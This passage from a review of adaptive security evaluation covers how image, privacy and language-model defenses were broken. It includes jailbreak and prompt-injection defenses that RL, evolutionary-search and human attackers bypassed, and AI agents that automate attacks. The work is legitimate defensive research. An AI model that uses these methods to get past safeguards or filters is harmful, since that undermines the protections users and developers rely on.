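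Tramèr's definition counts rejecting a clean image as an error, but not rejecting an altered one, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) penalizes rejections of altered images by an amount that depends on the size of the change. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses the reduction to derive a practical defense that combines rejection with access to the unlabeled test inputs.

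### Tuning, and when to stop

Some defenses fall without any such insight. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. For each network, take the vector of probabilities it gives to the classes other than the true one, scale it to length one, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix *M̃*. The diversity measure is

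$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(\tilde{M}^\top \tilde{M}),$$

the squared volume that the vectors span. It is zero when two networks rank and weigh the wrong classes identically. The hope is that an example that fools one member will then be less likely to fool the others.

The defense doesn't stop an attacker from computing the gradient of the whole ensemble. Its reported accuracy was 48% at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this in stages to 26%, 20%, 10%, 7%, 5% and finally 0%, only by improving how they ran and optimized existing attacks. A tester who stopped at 20% would have refuted the claim but still greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

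Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a defense by Xuwang Yin and colleagues, raises the opposite problem, because accuracy did not go to zero. It trains a separate detector for each class, and the original attack used an inconsistent loss. A loss would be inconsistent if, for example, it added the classifier's score for any wrong class to the acceptance score of any wrong-class detector. It could be very high when the classifier predicts "dog" and the cat detector accepts the image, even though the dog detector rejects the image and the attack has failed.

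With a consistent loss, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% for another. They stopped there, having already disproved the defense's claims. Some real robustness is also plausible because the detectors learn from adversarial examples, so a tester has no reason to assume that the strongest attack would reduce accuracy to zero. The 37% is still only an upper bound on the second version's accuracy under attack.

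ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The paper also combines this method with adversarial training. The full defense did not keep its claimed accuracy, but the base classifier retained some robustness. Tramèr and colleagues' results on the thirteen defenses apply to particular implementations and their reported figures, and they do not call the underlying ideas worthless.

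### Testing the attack itself

The only sure way for a reader of a defense paper to expose a weak attack is to build a better one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) proposes a test that takes less work, which is to plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the model and check whether the original attack finds it.

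For each image, the test keeps every layer of the network except the last. It samples points inside the permitted region (999 for most defenses) and usually one point on its boundary, at a corner of the ℓ∞ box. It then trains a new linear last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the boundary point in the other. If this layer separates the two groups perfectly, the boundary point is an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs a score of 0.95 to pass.

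Passing the test means nothing if random sampling also finds the planted region, so Zimmermann and colleagues run a random attack for comparison. They make the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point. On a defense by Aamir Mustafa and colleagues, the harder test lowered the scores of the original PGD attack and a newer automatic version, while a third attack kept a perfect score. The three attacks reduced the real defense's accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% respectively, so the attack with the perfect test score was also the strongest.

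Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example is one that the detector does not flag. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely flags anything in the modified task. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find an example that the detector does flag. A sound attack has to pass both versions.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen defenses, including six of the thirteen from 2020. Eleven of the original evaluations failed the test. Nobody had yet broken two of these defenses. The attack on one of them, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04, and its code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. Fixing that and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a score of 1.0. The attack on the other, a detector by Puyudi Yang and colleagues, scored 0.26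 and 0.63 because it ignored the detector. A new attack that also matched the internal features of a clean image scored 0.99.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ budgets, including those for the two newly broken defenses.

| Defense | Metric | ε | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Odds are Odd* | Detection rate | 8/255 | 71.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Robust accuracy | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
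| Mustafa and colleagues | Robust accuracy | 8/255 | 32.32% | 0.71% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Robust accuracy | 8/255 | 60.15% | 1% or less |
| Yang and colleagues | Robust accuracy with detection | 8/255 | 99% | under 12% |

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the researchers had aimed the attack away from the model's predicted class instead of the true class, so on images the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this flaw because the modified model always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, since random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time.

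Four attacks failed the test even though they broke a defense. An attack that fails can therefore still be useful, but a stronger one probably exists, and the accuracy measured with the failing attack likely overstates the defense's robustness. The test's standard construction assumes a linear last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two defenses without one and expect researchers with more unusual designs to build their own versions.

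## Adaptive evaluation in his group at ETH Zurich

Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich, the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab, says it usually designs attacks that probe a system's worst-case performance. The group has kept testing defenses for image classifiers, including the 2024 defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It has also applied adaptive testing to privacy defenses and language models, where testers can't set a limit on pixel changes and have no attack as dependable as PGD. The main difficulty was deciding whose data to attack in the privacy work, and finding an automated attack strong enough to rely on in the language model work.

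### The most exposed records

A model can memorize parts of its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to the model guesses whether a particular record, say one patient's scan, was in the training set. Most evaluations of privacy defenses use this attack.

Differential privacy gives provable protection by limiting how much any single record can influence the trained model. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each record's contribution to a training step and adds random noise. A smaller value of the parameter ε (unrelated to the perturbation budget) means a stronger guarantee. Strong guarantees greatly reduce accuracy, so other researchers have proposed defenses without proofs that seem to protect records with less loss of accuracy. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five of them on CIFAR-10.

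Their starting point was an attack called LiRA. To attack a record *x*, LiRA trains many models of its own, some with *x* and some without, and notes a score for *x* on each, such as the model's confidence in the correct label. It fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that saw *x* and another to the rest. Then it takes the score *s* from the model under attack and computes

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\mathrm{in}}, \sigma_{\mathrm{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\mathrm{out}}, \sigma_{\mathrm{out}}^2)}.$$

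A high ratio suggests that *x* was in the training data. Evaluators usually set a threshold so that the attack wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members, and report the share of members it finds (the true positive rate, TPR).

Aerni and colleagues showed what is wrong with this measure by inventing an absurd defense. It announces whether one particular person's record is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Over a dataset *D*, any attack on it satisfies

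$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|},$$

where FPR is the share of non-members wrongly accused. With 50,000 records, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defense passes the test although one person has no privacy at all. Adding more records makes it look even better.

Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues found that LiRA identified 4% of members across the whole dataset on undefended CIFAR-10 models. They then used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data, to measure the attack's success on each image separately. The true positive rate for the most vulnerable image was 99.9%. The most vulnerable images were mislabeled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labeled "truck" or a boat on land.

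Training 20,000 models for every defense is impractical, so the researchers planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as exposed as the worst real one, and trained 64 models that each included a random half of them. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives, enough to measure. Using the 500 most exposed real images as canaries gave a TPR of only 63%, because exposure drops off quickly down the list, while images with random wrong labels came close to the 99.9%. Canaries also must not resemble one another, because a model trained on many pictures of boats on land learns that boats can be on land, and then none of those pictures stands out.

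Both the attack and the canaries had to fit the defense. HAMP, for example, randomizes a model's confidence scores but keeps the order of the classes, and the standard attack, LiRA, found only 2.1% of members. Aerni and colleagues ignored the scores and checked whether the model still gave the right label on 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image, which found almost three times as many. As with gradient masking, the defense had mostly disabled the signal that LiRA uses.

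SELENA trains several "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains the final model on each image using only the outputs of teachers that weren't trained on that image. The SELENA paper proves that these outputs reveal nothing about an image's membership if the attacker queries only that image. The proof doesn't cover queries on a near-duplicate. A teacher trained on a mislabeled image may assign the same wrong label to the near-duplicate, and the final model can then learn that label. The attack's TPR was 13.8% on mislabeled canaries and 52.7% on mislabeled canaries with a duplicate. The second rate is near 50% because the duplicate was in the training set only half the time. The SELENA paper describes such pairs as unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

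A third defense trains its final model only on synthetic images, and some earlier work had argued for its privacy by visually comparing those images with the originals. On average, it looked like one of the most private of the five defenses, but the attack found 72.2% of its mislabeled canaries, the second-worst result. The fourth, RelaxLoss, keeps the training loss from falling too low, and it also leaked heavily on mislabeled canaries.

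The fifth defense learns image features without labels, so mislabeled images would not work as canaries. Aerni and colleagues used ImageNet pictures instead and reached a TPR of up to 65% with an attack on the model's internal features. This result is harder to interpret because an ImageNet picture may be more exposed than any image in CIFAR-10. They chose canaries for each defense by reasoning about how it works, and they describe finding a systematic way to choose strong canaries as an open problem.

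Across the five defenses, the TPR on canaries was between 2 and more than 50 times the rate on random images. To test whether any accurate model would leak this much, Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored its formal guarantee. None of the evaluations they re-examined had used a DP-SGD baseline above 80% accuracy. Their two versions reached at least 88% and 91%, with ε above 3,000 and above 100 million, which is too high for the guarantee to be meaningful. Even so, HAMP, the most private of the five defenses, was slightly less accurate than the first version and leaked ten times as much. Defenses about as accurate as the second version leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

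Two of the five defenses were slightly more accurate than either version, at 92–93%. When the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, it protected the canaries less well. It may be impossible to preserve privacy at that accuracy, since a model may have to memorize some rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

### Language models

Researchers who defend language models mostly worry about two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce content that its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user. In 2025, Javier Rando and colleagues at the lab published a position paper on such problems, titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

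In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, with Tramèr as one of the main contributors, tested twelve published defenses for language models. They considered evaluations of such defenses worse than those of image defenses a decade earlier. Most defense papers used a fixed list of known attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose optimizer with little compute and without adapting it to the defense.

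Nasr and colleagues could not just switch to PGD, because text consists of separate words and a small change in wording can change a model's behavior unpredictably. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They still find gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend three alternatives that work directly on text. One uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, another repeatedly mutates candidate attacks and keeps the best, and the third has people write them. For each defense, they picked the method they expected to work best. They also checked the attacks by hand, because the models that researchers use to grade outputs are easy to fool.

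| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Stresses the user's task in the prompt | Evolutionary search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
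| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives the model a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Evolutionary search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

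The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. On fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks with different goals, so they cannot be used to rank the defenses. MELON's two figures show how much more often the same attack can succeed when the attacker knows the defense.

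Nasr and colleagues compare the three defenses that train on attacks with early adversarial training for images, which failed against attacks stronger than those used in training. Researchers fixed this for images by training on strong attacks, but that is harder to do for language models as long as strong attacks on them remain slow and require a lot of compute.

They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario, including 265 on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. The evolutionary search and the contestants both attacked a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. With image classifiers, a short program usually does better than any person, so human attackers were unnecessary in the earlier papers.

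### Is the attacker too strong?

Few real attackers have a cluster of GPUs, and none is a team of 500 people. A test that allows both may therefore overstate how often a defense would fail in practice.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers traditionally assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A defense can legitimately rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defense as secure in that sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. They leave it to future work to determine how little computation an attacker would need, and they grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

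Later experiments suggest that much of the effect does not require large resources. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, ran the attacking and defending models on one consumer graphics card and allowed ten attempts per goal. Attack success was 8 to 40 percentage points higher than on a fixed benchmark. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 9.7% to 45.0% against their own defense and from 34.0% to 74.3% with no defense.

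Much of this rise came from repeated attempts. The first attempt did about as well as the fixed benchmark, and the attacker achieved 41 of 100 sampled goals against the defended model without seeing its replies. So when a paper compares one fixed attempt with many adaptive ones, part of the gap comes from the number of attempts rather than from adaptation.

Both models in that experiment were small. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which language models attack other models over several rounds, reports lower figures for stronger models. Attack success was 0–1% when only the first round counted and 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 8.3% and GPT-5.4 at 11.1%. These attackers did not search as hard as Nasr and colleagues did, so the results do not contradict theirs, but 90% is a poor starting point for estimating everyday risk.

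The objection therefore applies to using these success rates as forecasts. It does little to support the original claims, since a defense paper that reports near-zero attack success without stating a limit on attempts or computation claims more than it tested. A developer who only wants to make attacks harder could report how many attempts or how much computation an attacker needs.

### What defense papers do in 2026

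The argument for adaptive tests now appears regularly in papers on defenses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites Nasr and colleagues on the brittleness of static defenses, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), on detecting prompt injections, calls adaptive attacks "the current frontier". Some papers both cite the work and run adaptive tests. *Trident* (2026), a defense for AI agents, has an appendix of attacks tuned against it. An automated search ran separately against each defense being compared. The search started from templates that included two written specifically against Trident, and most of the final test cases were not used in it.

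*APEX* (2026), another defense for agents, reports an attack success rate of 0% under adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. On a third, the researchers tried an automated attack called AutoDojo but left it out of the reported adaptive tests because it barely improved on the original attacks. This benchmark therefore provides little evidence either way, and the researchers acknowledge that a broader evaluation would need other attacks.

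Adaptive testing is still uneven for defenses against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs private training data from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a defense whose designers varied the attack's loss function and learning rate. They never combined a cross-entropy loss with a higher learning rate, so they missed a weakness that this combination exposed.

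### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack, released the same year, runs four attacks in sequence and needs no tuning. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed.

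Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, which had lowered the reported robustness of almost every model they tested. To keep the results reliable, they excluded three kinds of defense:

- Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their inputs. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, but someone has to choose the stand-in function.
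- Models that make random choices. EOT often helps but is not always enough, and the same image can get different answers on different runs.
- Models that run an optimization loop on each input. Testing them usually takes a combination of hand-crafted loss functions.

These are largely the defenses that had needed hand-built attacks in 2018, so the leaderboard can be automated partly because it excludes the hard cases. Croce and colleagues said they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test appeared. AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that meets the rules. On one such model, the black-box attack did more than ten points better than the white-box attacks, a known warning sign. Running the black-box attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut the model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

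In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Its training set included 300 million synthetic images. The runner-up was the same network with an added component called MeanSparse. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%, which would have put the model first, but PGD with BPDA, an attack adapted to the component, reduced this to 73.10%.

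Changes that are hard to see can fool even the top model on more than a quarter of the test images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training still survives adaptive tests but scales poorly with model size.

AutoAttack automates a fixed procedure. An AI agent that reads a defense's code and writes an attack for it would automate the adaptation itself, which Tramèr and colleagues thought needed a person. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues, tested whether language models can do this. From more than 600,000 papers, the researchers selected 211 varied defenses with public code and got 46 of them to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as clean exercises for students. An agent "broke" a defense if it cut accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unaltered images.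 The attacks in the 2020 paper often cut accuracy further. The researchers also warn that a success here does not refute a defense's original claim, because they sometimes simplified the defense or used different settings.

Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real implementations, so success on tidy code is a poor predictor of success on research code.

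In the benchmark's first version, from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It mounted working FGSM attacks on 13 and PGD attacks on 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow the gradient but never worked out how to repair it. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary software work. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

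Those scores belong to models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. This kind of search for better general attacks is easier to automate than diagnosing one unfamiliar defense, because every attempt gets a score to improve on.

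The 2020 claim still holds for any fixed attack that testers run unchanged on every defense, as the exclusions in RobustBench and the MeanSparse result illustrate. It no longer holds if it means that only people can adapt an attack, because by 2025 agents had done so for more than a third of the real implementations. Testers can now start with both an agent and AutoAttack.
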